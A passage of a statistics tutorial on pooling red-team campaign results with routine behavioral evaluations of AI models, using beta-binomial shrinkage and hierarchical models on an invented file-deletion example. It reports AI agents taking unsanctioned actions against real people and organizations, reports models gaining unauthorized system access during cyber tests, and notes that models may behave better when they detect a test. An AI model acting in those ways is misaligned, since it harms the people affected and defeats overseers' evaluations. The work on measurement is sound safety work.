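# Shrinkage Methods for Combining Red-Team Findings with Broad Behavioral Evaluations

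## Two kinds of safety evidence and what each measures

Shrinkage methods estimate several related quantities together. Each quantity often has too little data for a reliable estimate of its own, so the method moves its estimate part of the way towards a value based on the rest of the data. Statisticians use these methods to compare hospitals, schools and small districts, where a few bad outcomes can make an ordinary one look terrible. Evaluators of AI models have a similar problem, with the complication that their evidence about a single kind of failure often comes from two very different types of test.

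In a hypothetical example, evaluators test a model for 20 categories of undesirable behavior. They score 10,000 routine conversations in each category and find 40 failures among all 200,000, or 1 in 5,000. One category, deleting files without permission, has 1 failure in its 10,000 conversations. Separately, testers run 12 independent campaigns in which they do their best to make the model delete files without permission, and three succeed.

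The red-team failure rate of 25% (3 of 12 campaigns) is 2,500 times the broad evaluation's rate of 1 in 10,000. Luck cannot explain the gap, because if each campaign had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, three or more successes in 12 would occur about twice in ten billion repetitions. Adding the counts together gives 4 failures in 10,012 trials, or about 0.04%, but that number mostly reflects how many trials of each kind were run. If the testers had run 120 campaigns and succeeded in 30, the combined rate would be 0.3%, even with no change in the model's behavior.

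### Red-teaming and broad behavioral evaluations

The US standards agency NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. In practice, a tester, who may be a person or another AI model, writes prompts, documents or whole tasks that seem likely to cause a particular failure, watches what happens and adjusts. A *red-team finding* is a failure that testers produce through this search. A *campaign* is one complete, independent attempt that starts fresh and ends when the tester succeeds or gives up.

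Developers do much of this testing themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release in September, covers attacks by the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, and further tests by Gray Swan, a firm that specializes in attacking AI systems. Gray Swan also recruits the public through contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 since September 2024, with over $1 million in prizes. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. People sometimes call all of this testing "red-teaming". CSET, a Georgetown University research center, objects to that usage in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* because it considers red-teaming one phase of a broader process.

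In a *broad behavioral evaluation*, evaluators take a large sample of ordinary or ordinary-looking use, let the model respond, and score every response against a list of failures. The results are *routine data*. Developers are best placed to collect them because they have the user traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), for instance, covers 20 behaviors and about 1.3 million conversations.

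The Astra card contains both kinds of evidence. OpenAI reports workplace tests with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, in which the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took a destructive action 2.9% of the time and Astra 0.0%. It also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, where Astra still sometimes overreached but misaligned behavior was very uncommon overall. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult conversation tests are "not representative of average production traffic". Most of the statistics of combining the two sources follows from that warning.

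### What goes into a failure rate

A *failure rate* is the probability of a defined failure per trial, under a stated distribution of inputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues against treating this rate as a property of the model, because changing the elicitation method, scoring rule, threat model or sampling protocol changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

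Inputs matter most. Every input x has an *elicitation probability* e(x), the chance of a failure when the model answers that one fixed input afresh. If D(x) is the share of trials that use input x, the failure rate under D is

p(D) = Σ D(x) × e(x),

summed over all inputs. The model determines e(x). Users determine D in deployment, and the evaluator determines it in a test.

Small changes to the inputs can have large effects. In *PropensityBench* (2025), Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues gave models a choice between a safe tool and a harmful one that did the same job. OpenAI's o4-mini's score for choosing the harmful tool rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave that tool an innocent-sounding name, though its function and the explicit warnings about it stayed the same. Red-teaming exploits this sensitivity. The tester looks for inputs with a high e(x), so the test distribution is concentrated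 where the search succeeds. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain that such a search shows which inputs make a model fail and how it fails, but not how probable those inputs were before the search.

Attack prompts also differ from ordinary ones. Kaur compared two public attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This makes them a poor sample of ordinary use, though they can still be useful tests of resistance to attack, since real attackers may well write similar prompts.

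The scoring rule comes next. At these volumes the judge that decides what counts as a failure is usually another AI model, and judges err. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. They show that a judge with 80% accuracy on two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true rate of 50%, can put one at 46% and the other at 60%, depending on which way it errs. For rare failures the trouble is worse. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 will flag about 11 conversations in 10,000, of which 10 are innocent. The 40 routine failures in the example are therefore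 worth something only if people read the flagged conversations and threw out the false alarms.

The trial unit probably causes more confusion than the rest. Gray Swan counts every user message in its contests as an attempt, and in one set of totals 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model. In the same totals, 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers (26%) got at least one break. Quoting either percentage without its unit can make the same contest look reassuring or dire.

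Repeated sampling has the same effect. An input with an elicitation probability of 1% has about a 98% chance of causing at least one failure in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues critique an older comparison of attack methods on the open model Llama 2. The comparison reported a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for its rival, but it allowed the first method 392 responses per harmful request and the second only one.

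For adaptive attacks, Kaur proposes counting each campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer, has run one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. The result in the example is therefore 3 of 12, regardless of how many prompts the testers sent. Kaur also shows how a fairly detailed disclosure can leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023) reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

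### Four questions about one failure

In the example, 25% is the estimated chance that a campaign by testers like these ends in an unauthorized deletion, and 1 in 10,000 is the estimated chance that a routine conversation does. Both can be accurate because they measure different things. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model is safe around files has at least four questions to ask, and the two datasets differ greatly in how much they help answer each one.

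A single genuine, reproducible deletion shows that the model can fail this way, and a red team is the quickest way to get one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", valuable even when nobody tries to compute a rate. No number of clean conversations can prove that the model can't fail this way. Kaur points out that zero failures under one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless some further assumption links the two.

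Nearly all the evidence about how often deletions happen in ordinary use comes from the routine data. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 deletions a day for a service with a million such conversations daily.

In the campaigns, the rate under attack was 3 in 12. That figure applies to attackers with roughly the testers' skill, tools and patience, and it would change with a different budget. Gray Swan's tests of Astra with 1,810 curated attacks show this dependence. OpenAI's system card reports the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts as 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same chart has separate values for 1 and 10 attempts.

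The risk from the worst input is the largest e(x) over all inputs, whereas the failure rates in ordinary use and under attack are averages over their respective distributions. An average can be the same for very different maximums. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common inputs. In one model, every input has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. In a second model, one input causes a deletion every time and the other 9,999 never do. Both models have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and a routine sample with one failure looks the same for both. An attacker would rarely succeed against the first model, but could delete files at will with the second after finding the bad input. Three successes in 12 campaigns are what one would expect from something closer to the second model, although they do not establish the maximum, because the testers may have missed the worst input. Anthropic's *Forecasting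 rare language model behaviors* treats the risk from the riskiest query as a quantity to forecast separately from the average.

Only the deletion rate across all sessions, ordinary and hostile together, lies between 1 in 10,000 and 25%. If 1 session in 1,000 were an attack comparable to a red-team campaign, the overall rate would be 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.25, or about 3.5 in 10,000, and most of the deletions would come from the attacks. Calculating the actual rate requires the share of sessions that are hostile, which neither dataset contains.

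### Counts, priors and shrinkage

Even within the routine data, where every trial is of the same kind, the raw count is a shaky guide. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the number of failures k follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. Now suppose that all 20 categories had the very same true rate, 1 in 5,000. Each would have 2 expected failures in 10,000 conversations. By chance alone, about three of the 20 would show no failures, and about one would show five or more. Someone reading the raw table would think the clean categories safe and the worst one alarming, and would be wrong on both counts. Ten thousand conversations is a small sample when the failure is this rare.

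This is the reason to shrink. Before looking at a category's own count, the evaluator writes down which failure rates seem plausible and how plausible each is; that is the *prior* distribution. For binomial counts the convenient choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which behaves like a record of a + b imaginary earlier trials, a of them failures. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a + b is the *prior strength*, the number of trials that the prior counts for. Updating takes only addition. After k failures in n real trials, the *posterior* distribution, which describes the plausible rates in light of the data, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is

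(a + k)/(a + b + n) = w × a/(a + b) + (1 − w) × k/n, with w = (a + b)/(a + b + n).

If the prior mean comes from the other categories, this reads

estimate = w × group value + (1 − w) × own value.

*Shrinkage* means moving a category's own estimate towards the value from the other data. The *shrinkage weight*, w, gets smaller as the number of real trials grows.

For file deletion, we use the average over all 20 categories, 2 failures per 10,000, as the group value and give it a prior strength of 10,000 trials. We chose that strength to make the arithmetic easy, and nothing so far justifies it. The prior is then Beta(2, 9,998), w is one half, and the estimate is 1.5 failures per 10,000, midway between the group's 2 and the category's own 1. With only 1,000 conversations and 1 failure, w would be 0.91 and the estimate would be 2.7 per 10,000, compared with the category's own 10. With 100,000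 conversations and 10 failures, w would be 0.09 and the estimate would be 1.09 per 10,000, close to the category's own 1.

Shrinkage reduces error only when a category's true rate is close enough to the group value. With w still at one half and the group value at 2 per 10,000, consider two categories. If the true rate is also 2 per 10,000, shrinkage lowers the typical error (the root of the average squared error) from 1.4 to 0.7 per 10,000. If the true rate is 10 per 10,000, shrinkage raises the typical error from 3.2 to 4.3 per 10,000, because it removes half of the real difference between the category and the group.

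The formula uses only counts and has no term for the kind of trial that produced them. With the same prior, the 12 campaigns give a w of 0.999 and an estimate of 5 in 10,012, or 0.05%. This is far below the red team's 25% because the prior adds 10,000 hypothetical routine conversations to the 12 campaigns.

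## How far one failure, or none, should move an estimate

Before pooling data, an evaluator needs to know how much a failure count on its own should move an estimate. This depends on the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed count if the failure rate were p. For n independent trials, the binomial formula gives a likelihood of (1 − p)ⁿ for no failures and n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ for exactly one. Likelihoods rank candidate rates by how well each would have predicted the data, but assigning probabilities to the rates themselves also requires a prior.

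### A clean record and the rule of three

If a category has no failures in n trials, a rate of zero fits the data best, but many other rates fit almost as well. An upper bound comes from asking how high the rate could be before a clean record became implausible. With 5% as the cutoff,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

After no failures in n independent trials, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate p. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations.

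For 10,000 routine conversations with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per 10,000. File deletion has one failure, and the same calculation with "at most one failure" in place of "none" gives about 4.7 per 10,000. If none of the 12 red-team campaigns had succeeded, the exact upper bound on their success rate would have been 22%, so the result would still have been compatible with a true success rate of one in five.

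A clean record is much less helpful for picking a single best estimate. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) are both standard priors that supposedly add no information, but after 10,000 clean trials the first gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 and the second about 1 in 20,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about this kind of conflict and recommends a prior that reflects what the analyst knows. It also warns that a conservative upper bound can backfire when someone uses it as the estimate in a later decision.

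### One failure compared with none

Kaur measures the worth of a result by its *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the result under a higher failure rate divided by its probability under a lower one. An evaluator who multiplies the prior odds on the higher rate by this ratio gets the new odds. Kaur states the ratio in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. If the higher rate is p and the lower one is r × p, the two ratios are

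no failures: [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

one failure: (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹.

Kaur sets r to one half, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim, and takes n = 520, the size of the public attack benchmark AdvBench. When a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is compared with a rate of 1 in 2,000, seeing no failures has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, or 0.375 bits in favor of the lower rate. Seeing one failure has a ratio of 1.54, or 0.625 bits in favor of the higher rate. Neither result should move an estimate very far, but one failure should move it more than none.

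The order reverses when the rates compared are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. A clean record now provides 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate, and a single failure also favors the lower rate, by 2.8 bits. A single failure does so because it is closer to the number of failures the lower rate predicts. At a rate of 1 in 100, the 520 prompts should produce about five failures, and the chance of exactly one is only 2.8%, whereas at 1 in 200 they should produce two or three, and the chance of exactly one is 19%.

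The two results carry equal evidence at a rate of roughly

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

which is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts. At twice that rate, a single failure is no evidence either way. Both points fall in proportion to 1/n, so a bigger test makes a clean record informative about rarer failures.

As p gets smaller, the evidence from one failure approaches log₂(1/r), so the limit depends only on r, the ratio of the two rates being compared. The limit is one bit when one rate is half the other, and log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, when one rate is a hundredth of the other. The table applies the same formulas to both comparisons.

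| Higher rate | Lower rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 3.8 bits for the lower | 2.8 bits for the lower |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.375 bits for the lower | 0.625 bits for the higher |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.04 bits for the lower | 0.96 bits for the higher |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 7.5 bits for the lower | 0.8 bits for the lower |
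| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.7 bits for the lower | 5.9 bits for the higher |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07 bits for the lower | 6.6 bits for the higher |

How strongly the single routine deletion in 10,000 conversations counts as evidence depends on which rates an evaluator is comparing. It favors a rate of 1 per 10,000 over 2 per 10,000, the average of the 20 categories, by about 1.4 to 1. If the evaluator suspected that the model deletes files only once in a million conversations, the same deletion favors 1 per 10,000 over that rate by 37 to 1.

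In a beta prior, the parameter a controls this sensitivity. Observing one failure instead of none multiplies the estimate by (a + 1)/a. With the earlier prior, Beta(2, 9,998), the multiplier is 1.5, and the estimate rises from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000. With a prior that has the same mean but a strength of 500 trials, a is 0.1, the multiplier is 11, and the estimate rises from about 0.1 to 1.05 per 10,000. Two evaluators who agree on the average rate can therefore revise their estimates by very different factors after the same failure.

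### How much evidence a decision needs

Kaur ties the amount of evidence required to the stakes. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Deployment minimizes the expected loss once the likelihood ratio falls to

τ = 1/(L × O₀).

If the prior odds are even and an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay, τ is 0.01. Choosing that factor of 100 is a hard judgment about losses. With this τ, a clean record needs 915 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, and 92,097 to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from half that. Ten thousand clean conversations about files would give a ratio of 0.61 in the second comparison, far above τ.

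Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 59% chance of completing AdvBench without a failure. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains. At a rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Comparing two models takes even more prompts, about 3,700 per model to detect a drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 with 80% reliability. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and the suites measure different things (XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much), so the audit covers sample sizes and is weak evidence about the quality of any suite.

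### Whether the failure can happen at all

The comparisons so far concern how often a failure occurs. Testing whether it can occur at all requires comparing the hypothesis that some input can make the model delete files without permission with the hypothesis that no input can. If no input can, a recorded deletion must be a testing error, such as a misread log or a sandbox whose instructions did grant permission. Kaur writes ε for the probability of such an error and gives the finding a likelihood ratio of 1/ε. The ratio for a clean record stays close to 1 at any feasible sample size, because a model that fails rarely enough would usually produce a clean record too.

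Reproduction matters so much because it reduces ε, and even a small ε can be too large. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000, after the previous 13,000 babies had all tested negative. The prior averaged 1 false positive per 1,000 healthy babies, and the 13,000 negative results lowered the expected false-positive rate to 1 in 14,000. Casey's chance of having the disorder was still only 5.3%, because false positives remained far more common than the disorder. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy.

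An unauthorized deletion is much less surprising in advance than a disorder that rare, and testers can check for it in the file system. Deletions also turned up in three of the 12 campaigns. Even if 1 campaign in 100 produced a spurious deletion, three or more would do so in only about 2 of every 10,000 sets of 12 campaigns, provided the errors were independent. A bug in a shared test environment would break that assumption, so testers should still try to reproduce at least one of the deletions in a fresh setup.

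A rerun that doesn't reproduce a failure is weak evidence for lowering the estimate. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single answers from the open model Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. If an input has an elicitation probability of 10%, three reruns will show no failure 73% of the time, and it takes 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

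We can be certain that a failure occurred and still know almost nothing about how often it happens. In a review of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic (2026) scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents across seven runs. In a simulated replication of the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The replication recreated the dangerous circumstances in every run, whereas only 9.2 million of the scanned transcripts showed signs of internet access. Neither the count from the scan nor the 80% rate is an estimate of how often customers would see such behavior. Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, but bases this on a judgment about circumstances rather than on dividing seven by 481 million.

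### Red-team campaigns as data

Three successes in 12 campaigns prove that deletions are possible. They can also help an evaluator estimate the model's risk, but only if the evaluator knows how often the same testers would succeed against other models. Let q₁ be the share of campaigns that succeed against a model with unacceptable risk and q₀ the share that succeed against a model with acceptable risk. Each success multiplies the odds of unacceptable risk by q₁/q₀, and each unsuccessful campaign multiplies them by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

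Suppose testers succeed in 25% of campaigns against unacceptable models (q₁ = 25%) and in 3 of 12 campaigns against the model being evaluated. If they succeed in 5% of campaigns against acceptable models, this result has a likelihood ratio of about 15 in favor of the model being unacceptable. If they succeed in 20%, the ratio is 1.1 and the result is almost no evidence either way. Interpreting a success rate therefore requires knowing the baseline rate against acceptable models.

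The baseline matters just as much when the red team finds nothing. In Kaur's illustration, one unsuccessful campaign provides 3.2 bits of evidence if such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaigns instead succeed against 85% of safe models, five unsuccessful ones together provide only 2.9 bits. Measuring q₁, the success rate against unsafe models, requires a reference model known to have the failure. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their testers do against them. Even a measured q₁ would be too optimistic for a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

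Multiplying the ratios also requires independent trials, and the count must use the same unit throughout. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper on training models to put a developer's instructions above a user's, shows that the unit can also change the apparent size of an improvement. Its 127 paid red-teamers could revise their attacks as often as they liked. They succeeded against GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks and 1.5% of attempts before the training, and on 11.7% of tasks and 0.4% of attempts after it. The improvement is larger by attempts (nearly fourfold) than by tasks (about threefold) because they made more attempts per task against the retrained model (52 compared with 33). Even the tasks are not fully independent, since each person attacked several.

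Starting a new run does not guarantee independence either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions but says they "were not separate incidents". One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Nineteen is therefore the wrong numerator for a failure rate, and 10 is doubtful too, because some runs made others more likely to fail. AISI concludes that the behavior was possible and that its likelihood in other settings is unknown.

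### Correlated prompts

Large benchmarks have a quieter version of the same problem. Evaluators often write a few hundred templates and generate many variants of each, and a model that fails on one variant will tend to fail on its siblings. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. The quotient is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would carry about as much information.

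Correcting for correlation between questions can greatly widen the margin of error. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions per underlying rule, with a correlation near 0.9 between questions that share a rule. This gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. At a score of 75%, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models. This case is extreme, but *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found dependence between prompts in several widely used benchmarks.

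If the 10,000 routine conversations came from 500 templates with 20 variants each, a correlation of only 0.1 within templates would give a design effect of 2.9 and an effective sample of about 3,400. After a clean record, the rule of three would give a bound near 9 per 10,000 instead of 3. This is only a rough guide, because the exact binomial bound needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the original count alongside one from a model in which the failure rate varies between clusters. Correlation should be a much smaller problem for conversations sampled at random from many users, although a single user or automated script can still contribute hundreds of near-copies.

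### Validity and judge errors

Even independent trials can measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, and a rate that fails either one should be left out of a pooled estimate. *Conceptual coherence* means that the rates estimate comparable quantities, with the same definition of success, distribution of attack goals and attacker resources. *Measurement validity* means that the prompts and the judge capture those quantities.

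Unequal numbers of tries, as in the Llama 2 comparison described earlier, violate the first condition. Another study, of 17 jailbreak methods, reported 88% success for the best method on the smaller Llama 2 chat model with about 50 tries per request, compared with 31% for plain requests tried once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries at a high randomness setting, 83% succeeded, although their judge differed from the study's. The study also did poorly on the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of its ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities.

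Judges add errors of their own. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two models. A human annotator counted successful attacks in 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 responses in total, fairly close to the annotator's 48, but only 13 were on both lists. A plausible total can thus consist mostly of wrong cases. (The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point and not the truth.)

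Asking the same judge about an item again adds very little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten verdicts from the same judge on one item from the VerifyBench benchmark carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts.

If the judge's error rates are known, the measured rate can in principle be corrected. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges, solves the earlier equation for the true rate:

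α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The judge from the previous section catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000. Eleven flags in 10,000 conversations give a corrected rate of 1.1 per 10,000, which is about right. But chance could easily produce 8 flags or 14, which would give corrected rates of −2.2 or 4.4 per 10,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the variance of the correction grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², so the correction quickly becomes less precise when the judge is poor.

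*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead estimates both of a judge's error rates from a small human-labeled set and adjusts the pass mark to account for them. For this judge, a limit of 1 true failure in 1,000 becomes a limit of 1.9 flags in 1,000. This is workable for common failures, but for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000, people still have to read the flagged conversations.

Reading the flagged conversations removes false alarms but does not recover the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a judge that caught only about 20% of the failure patterns in AI agents handling transactions, and concluded that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is not useful evidence of the true rate. When no failures are found in n conversations, the rule of three can account for misses by setting the upper bound at 3/(n × TPR), where TPR is the share of failures the judge catches. For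 10,000 conversations, the bound is 3.3 per 10,000 with a judge that catches 90% of failures, and 15 per 10,000 with one that catches 20%. With the weaker judge, the one confirmed routine failure in file deletion would suggest a true rate of about 5 per 10,000. That is well above the average of 2 per 10,000 for all 20 categories, unless the judge misses the same share of failures in the other 19.

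## Hierarchical Bayesian pooling across behavior categories

In the opening example, a prior worth 10,000 trials pulled the file-deletion estimate halfway to the average of all 20 categories. That strength was chosen only for convenience. With a *hierarchical model*, the evaluator instead assumes that the categories' failure rates are draws from one common distribution and infers its shape from all 20 counts together. This pulls each estimate strongly toward the average if the rates look alike, and only slightly if they don't. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, because it lies between using a single rate for every category and estimating each category separately.

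### The model line by line

For category j, with kⱼ failures in nⱼ trials and a failure rate of pⱼ, the model is

kⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

pⱼ ~ Beta(a, b)

(a, b) ~ hyperprior,

where ~ means "has the distribution". The binomial line covers luck within a category, and the beta line covers real differences between categories. The *hyperprior* is a prior on the prior: it states how plausible each pair of values a and b is before any counts come in. Most people find it easier to think about the average rate, a/(a + b), and the prior strength, a + b, and to put the hyperprior on those.

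If a and b were known, the posterior mean for each category would be the formula from the first section,

(a + kⱼ)/(a + b + nⱼ).

Since they are unknown, the model weighs every pair by how well it predicts the counts. Averaging the binomial over all possible values of pⱼ gives the *beta-binomial* distribution,

P(kⱼ | a, b) = C(nⱼ, kⱼ) × B(a + kⱼ, b + nⱼ − kⱼ) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. The weight of a pair is its hyperprior probability times the product of these terms over all 20 categories. The final estimate for a category is the weighted average of its posterior means. Suppose the counts left only two candidates, equally credible, with the same average of 2 per 10,000 and strengths of 2,500 and 10,000 trials. File deletion, with 1 failure in 10,000, would get 1.2 per 10,000 from the weaker prior and 1.5 from the stronger one, so its estimate would be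 1.35. (Empirical Bayes, the subject of the next section, takes a shortcut and uses the single best-fitting pair.)

The rest of this example uses the weaker candidate prior, Beta(0.5, 2499.5). Under this prior, half of all categories have a failure rate below about 0.9 per 10,000 conversations, and 1 in 20 have a rate above 7.7. If each of the 20 categories is tested with 10,000 conversations, the prior predicts that about 9 will have no failures and one or two will have eight or more. An evaluator who finds that prediction implausible should change the prior before looking at the results.

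With this prior, the shrinkage weight for a category with 10,000 conversations is only 0.2. The estimated failure rate per 10,000 conversations is 0.4 for a category with no failures, 1.2 for file deletion, and 6.8 for a category with 8 failures.

The same prior treats red-team campaigns very differently. Updating it with 3 failures in 12 campaigns, as if they were 12 routine trials, gives

(0.5 + 3)/(2,500 + 12) = 3.5/2,512,

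or about 0.14%, although the testers succeeded 25% of the time. As before, the prior's routine trials swamp the campaigns, and the result depends heavily on how many there are: the earlier prior, four times as strong, gave 0.05%. Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use or the rate under attack.

### The logistic form

The beta-binomial form is quick to compute, but it has no natural place for anything else the evaluator knows about a trial. The logistic form does. It works with the log-odds of failure, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and adds up effects:

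logit(pⱼ) = μ + cⱼ, with cⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²).

Here μ is the level of a typical category, cⱼ is how far category j departs from it, and τ is the spread between categories. A rate of 1 in 5,000 has a logit of about −8.5. If τ is 1, a category one standard deviation above the typical one has 2.7 times the odds of failure. Both μ and τ need priors. The posterior mean has no closed formula, so software estimates it by drawing thousands of samples from the posterior distribution.

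*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of this kind built at the UK's AI Security Institute. One demonstration compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks, each with between 257 and 3,498 questions. Each model had its own effect, each domain's effect was centered on its model's, and each benchmark's effect was centered on its domain's. A model's low score on one coding benchmark could therefore lower its estimate for the other. The analysis found much the same differences between the two models as ordinary t-tests, which is unsurprising with that many questions.

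Another of their demonstrations is closer to the safety problem, because the data were thin and lumpy. They ran four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of AI assistants, with about ten repeats per task, for 11,650 observations in all. On most tasks the success rate was either 0 or 1, with little in between. A logistic model with an ordinary binomial count fits such data badly. Luettgau and colleagues got a better fit by letting the success probability scatter around the logistic prediction p:

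θ ~ Beta(φ × p, φ × (1 − p)),

where φ works like a prior strength, and a small φ puts most of the probability near 0 and 1. This combines the two forms, with logistic effects for the average and a beta distribution for the scatter.

Failures like file deletion may well be concentrated in the same way, with a few inputs that nearly always cause a deletion and a great many that never do. If each routine conversation is a fresh random draw from ordinary use and the model answers it once, the failure count is still exactly binomial, however much the elicitation probabilities vary. The counts vary more than a binomial distribution predicts when evaluators run the same inputs, or close variants, many times.

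### Where the red-team campaigns go

A limited search found no published model that joins red-team campaigns and routine data in one hierarchy. Luettgau and colleagues list predicting red-team results from automated evaluations as future work. Kaur weighs one source of evidence at a time and leaves combining them to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. The options below therefore have no track record, and this section compares their designs on the invented example.

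An evaluator could add the 12 campaigns to the 10,000 conversations as extra trials in the file-deletion category. With the Beta(0.5, 2499.5) prior, the estimate becomes 4.5/12,512, or 3.6 per 10,000, three times the estimate from the routine data. Like adding the raw counts together, this wrongly treats a campaign and a conversation as the same kind of trial.

Alternatively, the campaigns could form a 21st group with its own rate, drawn from the same distribution as the rates of the 20 routine categories. If the prior is fixed, the routine estimate for file deletion then stays at 1.2 per 10,000, and the campaign success rate is estimated at the 0.14% calculated above. Under this prior, the probability of three or more successes in 12 trials is roughly 1 in 40 million, which is a strong reason to doubt that the campaign rate comes from the same distribution.

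If the model estimates the common distribution from the data, the misplaced group also distorts the estimates for the other categories. Suppose the 20 routine categories have logits with a standard deviation of 1 around −8.5. Adding one group at −1.1, the logit of 25%, raises the standard deviation to about 1.9 (treating the logits as exactly known). The model then shrinks all 20 routine estimates less, including those for flattery and privacy, even though the added group consists only of a dozen campaigns about files.

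The remaining design gives the campaigns an *adversarial offset*. The routine rate pⱼ and the campaign success rate qⱼ share the category effect, and the campaigns get an extra term:

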